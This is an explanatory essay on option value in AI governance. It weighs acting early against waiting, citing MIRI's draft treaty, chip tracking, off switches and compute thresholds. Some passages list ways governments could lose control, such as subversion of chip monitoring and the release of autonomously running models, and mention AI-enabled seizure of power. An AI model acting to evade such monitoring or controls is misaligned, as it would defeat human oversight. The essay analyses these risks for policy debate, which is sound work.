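# AI choices where waiting forfeits the option to act

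## When waiting keeps options open and when it loses them

Option value is the value of keeping a choice available until more is known. Economists developed the idea largely to explain why a careful decision-maker may delay. In AI governance it can instead be a reason to act sooner, because some actions are possible only for a while. Cutting off access to a model is one such action. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The models stayed offline for 18 days, until the department withdrew the controls on June 30. Access could be stopped and restored because such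 models typically run on servers inside the United States and customers reach them remotely, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains. If Anthropic had already published the models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can copy and run, the directive could not have cut off access.

### Why delay can be worth something

The economic argument for delay dates from 1974, when Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, considered irreversible development of land whose future value was uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reduces the argument to two periods. An owner can permanently develop a tract of land now or leave it wild. At the start of the second period, the owner learns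 θ, the facts that determine what each use of the land is worth. The second-period benefit is B(1, θ) for developed land and B(0, θ) for wild land. An owner who has kept the land wild can then choose the better use, so the expected second-period benefit of keeping it wild is E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}]. A planner who ignores the coming information and works with averages would put that benefit at max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}. The first amount minus the second is never negative, and this difference is the option value, which environmental economists often call quasi-option value.

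Suppose developed land will be worth 10 whatever happens, and wild land is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. Wild land is worth 8 on average, so an owner who must choose now should develop. But an owner who can wait to learn the value of wild land will develop if it is 0 and preserve if it is 16, for an average of 13. Waiting is therefore worth 3 more than developing now, even if the owner is not averse to risk.

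Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar argument to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can sink money into a factory now, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls, holds something like a financial option, which it loses when it builds. Fisher took this option value to be formally the same as quasi-option value. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), building on a 2005 correction by Mensink and Requate, shows that they differ. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to postpone. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net advantage of postponing, given that learning will happen. Arguments for delay often appeal to quasi-option value alone, but it can be positive even when postponing is a mistake.

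Delay is worthwhile only if society can learn while it waits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call the Arrow-Fisher setting one of "independent learning", in which knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. But AI may not allow independent learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms come to light only through use. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals the share of AI that society has adopted, so a society that adopts nothing learns nothing. If adoption is reversible, even a moderately pessimistic planner may do best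 to adopt AI fully and watch for harms. If it is irreversible, more caution is warranted, and for a middle range of beliefs the best policy is partial adoption.

The other condition, which is easier to miss, is that the option must still be available later. In the factory example, Fisher assumes that "the opportunity will be available in the second period" if the firm passes it up in the first. All the value of waiting depends on this assumption. It is reasonable for a wild valley, since the owner can still build there next year. But when an option expires, the choice really is now or never. Traeger considers a decision-maker who sees the choice that way, but mainly as an example of naive accounting that overlooks the possibility of postponing.

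### The Collingridge dilemma and a model of expiring actions

Technologies often violate Fisher's assumption. In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder partly because there is physically more to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also gives a political reason, attributing the loss of control to constituencies that grow up around a technology and have an interest in its continuance.

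Collingridge also recommended ways around the dilemma, which Genus and Stirling complain later writers have neglected. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure all raise that cost. On this view, how hard a technology is to control later depends partly on earlier choices, and a society can choose to reduce that difficulty.

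*When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "maturing" Markov decision process, a sequence of stages in which the decision-maker's information becomes finer while the set of available actions shrinks. A new stage begins only where both happen, and an expired action cannot return within the same cycle. The model is intended for commercial uses, such as ordering stock. On Monday, a shop can order from a cheap supplier, who then stops taking orders, or from a more expensive one, who will also take orders on Thursday. A better forecast of demand arrives between the two days. Ordering from the cheap supplier is an expiring action, while ordering from the expensive one is a persistent action because it remains available in the next stage.

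For the persistent actions, the authors compare three plans:

- J_now is the value of choosing the best persistent action and carrying it out immediately.
- J_delay is the value of choosing it now and carrying it out after the stage has ended.
- J_adapt is the value of seeing the new information first and choosing then.

The information gain, δ, is J_adapt minus J_delay. It has the same form as Fisher's option value, an expected maximum minus a maximum of expectations. The delay cost, c, is an upper bound on what any persistent action loses by being postponed, so J_now exceeds J_delay by at most c. By the theorem, if c is no greater than δ, the decision-maker can find a best current move among the expiring actions alone. In the shop example, postponing an order from the expensive supplier changes neither its price nor its arrival date, so the delay cost is zero and the shop never needs to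 place that order on Monday.

The theorem shows which decisions can safely wait, but it doesn't imply that every expiring option should be used. The set of expiring actions includes one that ends the stage, which lets all the others lapse and reveals the next piece of information. The proof depends on this action. Ending the stage is worth at least J_adapt, and when c is no greater than δ, J_adapt is at least J_now, so ending the stage does at least as well as any persistent action taken today. Deciding whether the shop should place the cheap Monday order or let it lapse requires a further comparison, and Liu and colleagues state that some expiring actions are not worth taking.

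A second theorem covers cases where the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. A persistent action, one that will still be available later, can then be worth taking now, but only if it beats the best expiring action. When a surcharge was added to late orders from the more expensive supplier, ordering early from that supplier first became necessary in some situations at a surcharge of about 0.54 times the cheaper supplier's unit price.

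In policy, the model mainly helps decide what to act on first. A rule that a legislature could pass just as well in three years can wait for better evidence, provided the delay does little damage. The legislature should give its limited attention now to measures that will no longer be possible by then. The analogy is weaker beyond that. The shop knows when the cheap supplier closes and what a lost sale costs, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. The stage also ends when chips ship or a rival publishes, whether or not a government has chosen to move on.

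### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether an option survives. Suppose a government can install a mechanism at a cost of 1. A danger later appears with probability 0.2, and it costs 20 without the mechanism or 2 with it. Installing now therefore has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4.

A government that waits spends nothing unless the danger shows. Let q be the chance that installing is still possible at that point. If it is, the government pays 1 for the mechanism and 2 for the reduced danger. If it is not, the danger costs the full 20. The expected cost of waiting is

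0.2 × [3q + 20(1 − q)] = 4 − 3.4q.

Waiting gives a loss of 0.6 when q is 1, which is clearly better than installing now, and a loss of 4 when q is 0, which is clearly worse. The two policies tie when q is about 0.76, so installing now can be right even when the option is more likely than not to survive.

Traeger's terms explain that threshold. Compared with never installing, installing now saves 2.6, the ordinary net present value. A government that waits, and is certain to be able to install later, saves 3.4, of which 2.6 comes from having the later chance and 0.8 from learning whether the danger is real before paying. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the net present value exceeds the sum of those two parts. If the option survives with probability q, waiting saves only 3.4q, so the rule becomes to act now if 2.6 is greater than 3.4q. At q = 0, this is the simple cost-benefit test that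 option-value research was meant to correct.

The prospect of learning something is not enough to justify waiting. With the same figures, at q = 0.5, learning is still worth 0.4 to a government that has waited, but waiting costs 0.9 more than installing at once.

The threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions, some of which can weaken the case for acting early. For instance, a mechanism may itself do harm by opening a security hole or inviting abuse.

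| Assumption | Acting now wins if q is below |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 0.76 |
| Installing early also does harm worth 1 | 0.47 |
| Installing does harm worth 1, early or late | 0.50 |
| Probability of danger 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Probability of danger 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Probability of danger 0.05 | never |

In the last row, waiting is the better choice even if the option is certain to vanish. The danger is too unlikely to justify the harm the mechanism does, and the imminent loss of the option doesn't change that. People who disagree about acting early on AI may therefore be disagreeing about q, the likelihood of the danger, or the harm the mechanism does, and evidence on one of these will not settle a dispute about another.

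Lead time, the time from deciding to act until the action takes effect, also enters into q. An option is no use if the danger arrives before the action can take effect. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require ways of checking whether exported AI chips have been diverted, illustrates such delays. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and in November 2026 it was still one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The House committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Even if the bill were enacted in December 2026, the requirement could come more than two and a half years after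 the bill was introduced.

### Three ways an option expires

How high q is depends on what is closing the window, the period during which someone can still use the option. In AI, windows close mainly because things spread, bargaining positions shift, and information gets out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It gives examples of each process and grades the examples by how hard they would be to reverse.

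Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it comparatively easy to find. But the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and smuggled chips may leave no records. Each chip sold adds to the installed base, the stock already in use, and a later government that wants to add a feature to those chips or inspect them must first find them. Barnett rates this spread as difficult to reverse. The option to act usually disappears gradually, as acting becomes harder, until no one is willing to make the effort. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, argues more generally that reversibility is a matter of degree, and so is the option value that delay retains.

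Bargaining positions can shift without any physical change to chips or models. The United States and China are currently the leading AI developers and the dominant powers, so an agreement between them could plausibly bring in their allies. If more countries came to matter in AI development, more governments would have to agree. A war between the two would probably end negotiations. Barnett treats such geopolitical changes as difficult to reverse, but a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible. That seems right, since governments do change their minds, so an option lost through politics may come back, while the others mostly will not.

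Published information is the hardest to take back. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one can verify that every copy of a model is gone. Research results spread in much the same way. Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by an estimated 3 to 60 times a year. Even at the low end, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and a rule that applies only to large clusters would no longer cover it. Barnett classes both the release of a dangerous model and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

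No one can identify a clear point of no return for any of these pathways. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, but the arithmetic only partly supports this. In the worked example, the loss from waiting falls linearly as q rises, so only the average estimate of q matters, and uncertainty about q favors neither acting early nor waiting. Uncertainty about the deadline does matter. A government that could see the deadline would gather information until the last safe moment and then install. If nobody can see it, the government must either install well before the need arises or accept some chance of being late.

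### Acquiring an ability and using it

In the example, installing the mechanism and using it are separate events. The government pays 1 to install it and uses it only if the danger appears, which happens in one case out of five. Much of the argument about early action on AI is about whether installation and use can stay separate in practice.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* distinguishes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would allow the world to stop frontier AI development on demand, from a "Halt", the decision to stop. It favours an eventual Halt, but argues that even people who see no need for one should want the switch to exist. Barnett makes much the same argument for a programme to track chips, develop monitoring and open diplomatic channels, steps that do not by themselves stop any AI development. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026)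 applies the idea to business, modelling firms that can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a limited pilot. The pilot earns no full operating return, but it builds know-how for a later deployment that the firm remains free to decline. It beats waiting exactly when the expected value of that know-how exceeds the pilot's cost.

If the separation holds, the two sides don't have to agree in advance that the danger is coming. Someone who thinks it unlikely need only accept that it is likely enough to make the ability worth securing, which in the example means a probability above about 0.06, even if the option is sure to vanish. Collingridge's advice to keep control costs low is similar, since a society that follows it gives up something now to make a later correction easier if one is needed.

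The separation is weaker in politics than in the model. Tewari's firm decides for itself whether to go beyond the pilot, but a government that builds a means of control hands it to its successors, who may use it on weaker grounds or for other ends. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department applied export-control law, which traditionally deals with items that move from one jurisdiction to another, to models that had stayed on their servers. Anyone weighing an ability to act should count the uses they would oppose among its harms. In the worked example, harm worth 1 from installing early lowers the threshold for acting now from 0.76 to 0.47.

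## The case for acting before the ability to act is lost

People who want governments to act early on AI worry that governments may one day decide to stop or slow its development and find that they no longer can. Not all of them want development to stop. Some opponents of restraint admit that, in some realistic cases, humanity might survive only by holding AI back. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith writes that their position in those cases amounts to "our plan is to die". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports "building the brakes" but doubts that every use of them would be wise.

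Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, has worked out the position in the most detail. MIRI holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, but a government does not have to share that view to want the option to act.

By Barnett's definition, the option survives if major governments could still sufficiently restrict further frontier AI development should they come to see it as an unacceptable risk. Barnett takes the restrictions from a treaty that MIRI researchers drafted in 2025. Under the treaty, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips so that they went nowhere else, and restrict research that would help people get round the limit. Each state would let others check its compliance. People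 could keep using existing models.

The regime targets training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not be enough, because training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many chips. Governments therefore have to act before a dangerous model is trained. Barnett also defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include a model that could substantially help to build a harmful successor.

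A government would need largely the same machinery even if it wanted only to slow AI or to require particular safety techniques. It would not need most of that machinery if it relied on legal liability and accepted less assurance.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett's full list of ratings covers fifteen pathways in four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
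|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Weakening of training limits | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run autonomously | None | None |
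| Political feasibility | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI company influence; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence |

Distributed training splits one large run across many small clusters, each of which might be too small for the rules to cover. Inference scaling gets more ability out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer, which a limit on training does not restrict.

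The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and reversing a "reversible" failure can mean giving up a lot. If states stopped trusting their chip monitors, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing AI too. A reversible failure can also cause a permanent one. Barnett marks a refusal of international verification as a failure that could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. A government might refuse inspectors one year and admit them the next, but someone could have trained the model in between.

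### A deadline nobody can see

Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself.

An older version of this argument concerns the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it this badly, outsiders are unlikely to see it coming. Yudkowsky also argues that a fire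 alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave the building, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and that signs of advanced AI will not have this effect because they will always be open to dispute. He expects people to stay about as uncertain as they are now until very shortly before advanced AI arrives.

A reader commenting on the essay compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on one. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty rolls.

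*Plan A by AI 2040*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts with low confidence that warnings will be more useful, growing to roughly the level needed to scare governments into an agreement. If so, governments may become willing to act even without a single undisputed signal. But Barnett's worry would remain, because a warning strong enough to move governments could still come after the chips had spread or the model had been trained.

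### Five preparations

Barnett recommends five things that governments could do now:

- Track existing AI chips, strengthen action against smuggling, and require new chips to carry location-tracking mechanisms that users cannot turn off.
- Keep the chip supply chain concentrated, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment.
- Pay for or require better ways of monitoring what chips are doing, robust enough to withstand attacks by states.
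- Track AI capabilities through mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors.
- Build diplomatic channels, above all between the United States and China, beginning with exchanges of information about data centres and capabilities.

Barnett says that these measures, which do not halt anything, impose relatively small costs. The case for starting early is strongest for measures that take a long time to prepare. *Radical Optionality* makes the related argument that institutions able to govern AI well take a long time to build, which justifies starting now whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology.

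However, the five measures mostly protect against the losses in the table that Barnett rates as difficult to reverse or reversible, such as untracked chips, scattered production and failed diplomacy. They would not slow algorithmic progress or stop a company from training a dangerous model, both of which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Tracking capabilities might give a government some warning, but the government would still have to act on it. Because the programme halts nothing, it could not do much more than make a later regime quicker to set up, while some of the conditions that regime depends on continued to erode.

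### Why not leave it to later and wiser people?

Another reason to wait is that future decision-makers may have far better advice, including from AI. On this view, only AI safety needs attention now, because if it fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligent AI can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept part of this argument. They see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, for example, because it will probably arrive late, when much better help is available.

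The case for acting early is that some decisions cannot wait for more capable AI to help, for two main reasons. The first is that some problems will arrive before that help does. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and could then control the more capable AI that was supposed to fix such problems. The second is that some solutions are available only early. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will lead. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advice would not necessarily speed that up much. Precedents can also last a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years, and states are now setting norms for autonomous weapons.

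Acting early can also be a way to postpone a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement to temporarily ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people can decide how to share out space after they have better advice. The agreement has to be in place before any launch, because a probe would be very hard to call back.

The case for acting early shows that some choices expire, but not which option governments should choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Barnett wants to keep the supply chain narrow so that inspectors can watch it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that faster algorithmic progress now is one way to make a later burst of AI-driven research less abrupt, whereas Barnett counts such progress among the hardest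 losses to reverse. Both sides want to act while they still can, and each side's policy would help to remove the other's chance to act.

### Limits now

The stronger position is that states should agree on limits now, not just prepare to impose them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, 2025) sets out the draft treaty that Barnett's later paper takes as its model. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely, which might take decades.

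The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead a coalition that makes its main decisions by consensus. Scher and colleagues want both countries in from the start because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

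These limits would constrain developers immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed ceiling. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted compute. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They assume that efficiency triples each year, the low end of Barnett's range. The 16-chip limit would then have to fall by a factor of three each year to hold unmonitored clusters to the same capability, and it would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would have to cover those one to two years later. The parties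 to a treaty that controlled only chips would soon have to either monitor people's homes or give up.

They argue against pausing later because governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, and nobody can predict which training run will produce one. They also expect that during a delay more chips will spread and states will have time to build secret facilities. They believe the agreement would work technically if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. They therefore propose introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

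This position is harder to defend as a way of keeping options open. Scher and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse, the loss of America's lead, possible leaks of secrets during inspections, and harm to industry and financial markets. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the others could use that time to ensure it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Joining would therefore secure the option to restrain AI partly by giving up the option to build it.

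Carlsmith estimates that, if a pause worked as intended, each further year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years. It is less certain that a real pause would hold, because rival states would struggle to verify that neither was secretly researching algorithms. If the leader paused and algorithms kept improving elsewhere at their past rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that banned techniques and computing power would accumulate during a long pause, so a state that broke the deal could leap ahead almost at once.

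### What would count against acting early

An unseen point of no return is a reason to act early only if the action would help and would not be too burdensome. Of Barnett's five measures, sharing information and funding research are modest steps. Requiring every new chip to prove its location to function is a larger one, and so is Barnett's suggestion of limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so that they would have to rent computing power instead. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends chip rules by comparing them with the rules for controlled medicines, which cover factories, pharmacies and customers, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. That is some evidence that tracking need not raise prices much, but it is weaker evidence about chips that stop working when a check fails.

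Another problem is that if nobody can ever see the deadline, the same reasoning supports acting at every date. It would have supported acting in 2017, before anyone had trained a large language model of the present kind, when governments would have had to guess what to control. Nine years later, Barnett still thinks governments have time to act, which implies that waiting, despite its drawbacks, did not forfeit the option.

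The case for acting now depends on how likely the option is to disappear in a given year. In the earlier worked example, acting at once was better if the option's chance of surviving until the danger appeared was below about 0.76. If the danger is five years away and the risk of losing the option is the same every year, acting now is better only when that risk is above roughly 5 percent a year. If the danger is ten years away, the threshold is just under 3 percent. A government that can't see the deadline can't tell from that alone whether the annual risk is 1 percent or 10 percent.

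The case for acting now rather than in 2017 rests on Barnett's evidence about how fast the ability to act is being lost. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, researchers keep publishing better methods of distributed training, and companies are racing to automate AI research. These trends can be measured, and the measurements could show that they are slower or less harmful than Barnett fears.

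A more hopeful estimate for hardware comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI jointly in the late 2020s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly because large data centres are hard to hide and sellers keep records. It also calculates that a state secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If both figures are right, governments are not about to lose the chance to track hardware. Scher and colleagues would reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which can grow even if their share stays small. A yearly inventory would help settle this, and governments would learn more from it than from further argument about whether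 a point of no return exists.

Other findings would weaken the case too. A reliable way to prove that a developer had deleted every copy of a model would make the creation of a dangerous one easier to reverse. If algorithmic progress turned out to depend heavily on large experiments, controlling chips would also slow research, and the limits would last longer. The argument could also fail because it is already too late to act early. Barnett assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, although the definition covers any that could substantially help to build a harmful successor. If a developer already has such a model, tracking large clusters would no longer be enough, and governments would need the far more intrusive controls on use that early action was meant to avoid.

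Yudkowsky asks that people who favor waiting produce a schedule of what they would do and when. People who favor acting early should likewise state a rate of chip spread or algorithmic progress below which they would agree that governments could wait. Barnett names these trends but sets no such threshold, and says that the field does not yet understand AI development well enough to define one.

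## The case for waiting

Most people who oppose early restrictions on AI accept that AI carries risks, and many would start some preparations now. They object to governments adopting detailed rules and strong powers before anyone knows what those should cover. In terms of the worked example, they think a mechanism installed early often does harm of its own, and that a government can limit the damage without it.

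### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

AI policy writer Leicht argues in the July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* that good AI policy depends on technical facts, which change faster than legislatures can work. Legislators have to decide whether to regulate models, the systems built on them or the companies that develop them, and the right choice depends on where AI gets its abilities. If they come mainly from very large training runs, a law can identify powerful models by the size of the run. If they come largely from letting a finished model compute for a long time before it answers, that test works badly. Leicht admits to having no strong answer to what comprehensive AI law the US government should pass.

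The main example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 as a law that sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, before the Act was published in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Leicht says that the technology then shifted again, towards heavy computation at run time, and that the new chapter needed further adjustment through a code of practice.

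Leicht finds no reliable signal of when the direction of AI will be clear enough for a government to stop waiting. Chip purchases reveal little, because the same chips can train or run almost any kind of model. Researchers sometimes publish a breakthrough years before it matters, and sometimes the public first learns of it from a finished product. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to measure, but after a sudden jump in AI ability they could appear too late to be useful. Leicht concedes that governments may be sure a development deserves their attention only "once it's already too late".

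That concession weakens the argument, because a technology that never settles always seems to justify waiting, just as an unseen deadline always seems to justify acting. On Leicht's evidence, governments that wait may learn mostly about the last technical approach, when they need to know about the next one.

### What early rules and powers can cost

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, add that a bad rule can change how people use a technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. Regulation during that time can fix categories too early. A law might label all AI in hiring or insurance "high-risk", although an insurer may use one program to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms. A law that recognises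 only automated and non-automated decisions would discourage new forms of human oversight between the two. Once companies and officials have organised themselves around such categories, they have reasons to defend them, which is the political half of the Collingridge dilemma.

Strong powers carry a different danger. History shows that emergency powers can spread, although governments sometimes give them up. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay of May 2026, calls a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens toolmakers instead of those who misuse the tools, or bypasses normal lawmaking. After terrorists took up dynamite, the US government expanded FBI surveillance. It later restricted exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had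 released some, and sought access to private messages through schemes such as the Clipper chip. Courts and later administrations rolled back the encryption controls, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI controls to expand because AI keeps getting cheaper. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to extend its controls from chips to open-weight models, then perhaps to ordinary customer access and published research. The shrinking chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty is an example of the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

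Restrictions can also delay benefits. If a rule keeps a useful medical tool off the market for a year, the patients who needed it that year permanently lose that benefit. A calculation that counts only catastrophes leaves out this loss. The delay varies by rule. A duty to report a training run delays very little, while a ban on large runs could delay a great deal. Some rules speed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the US law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid and the 2016 rules that cleared the way for commercial drones.

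They would also reject the arithmetic in the worked example, because nobody has a precise model of AI catastrophes or a record of them like the one insurers use to estimate the chance of a car crash, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. The uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a government that declines to act is still betting that the danger is unlikely, distant or manageable.

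### Resilience as the alternative

The policy that Narayanan and Kapoor favour most is resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It includes measures taken beforehand that make an attack less damaging or recovery faster. They sort these measures into four groups:

- Protecting democratic institutions in general, including the free press and fair labour markets.
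- Building the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks, transparency requirements and technical expertise in government.
- Measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as promoting open models and competition.

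They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. Computer security is their best precedent. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download the tools, but defenders had better access to the systems under test and used the tools to fix the flaws first. In biology, an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can therefore stop some attackers, whether the instructions came from an AI model, a website or a textbook.

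These defences, unlike a limit on chips, do not fail all at once when someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. They also change the worked example, in which the danger causes a loss of 20 if the government has no mechanism. Suppose better defences, which the government would pay for in any case, cut this loss to 10. Acting now is then better only if the option's chance of surviving is below about 0.43, down from 0.76. If the defences cut the loss below 7, waiting is better even if the option is certain to vanish.

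### How compute thresholds aged

Training-compute thresholds are a test of these arguments, because lawmakers adopted them early and the technology then changed. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the "systemic risk" class and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. Training compute is attractive as a measure partly because developers can predict it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act assumes developers allocate computing power before training starts, and so will know early whether they will exceed the threshold.

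The number of operations is useful only if it tracks what a model can do, and at least three developments have weakened that link. The most gradual is rising efficiency. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the low estimate given earlier, a developer in 2026 can match a 2023 model that took 10^25 operations with about 4 × 10^23. That is far below the European threshold.

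Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, further weakened the link between training computation and capability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it receives 10,000 times more computation at run time. Someone has to pay for the extra computation on every task. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the European nor the American threshold counted run-time computation.

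Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that distillation separates a model's abilities from the original training run, and that teaching a model to reason can take very little extra computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that further training of an existing model usually takes less than 1 percent of the computing that went into the model. It also quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

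Meanwhile, the largest training runs kept growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts that the number of public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs will rise from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 from two to 81. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 because leading models now take about 10^27. He fears that smaller developers would bear costs meant for the largest.

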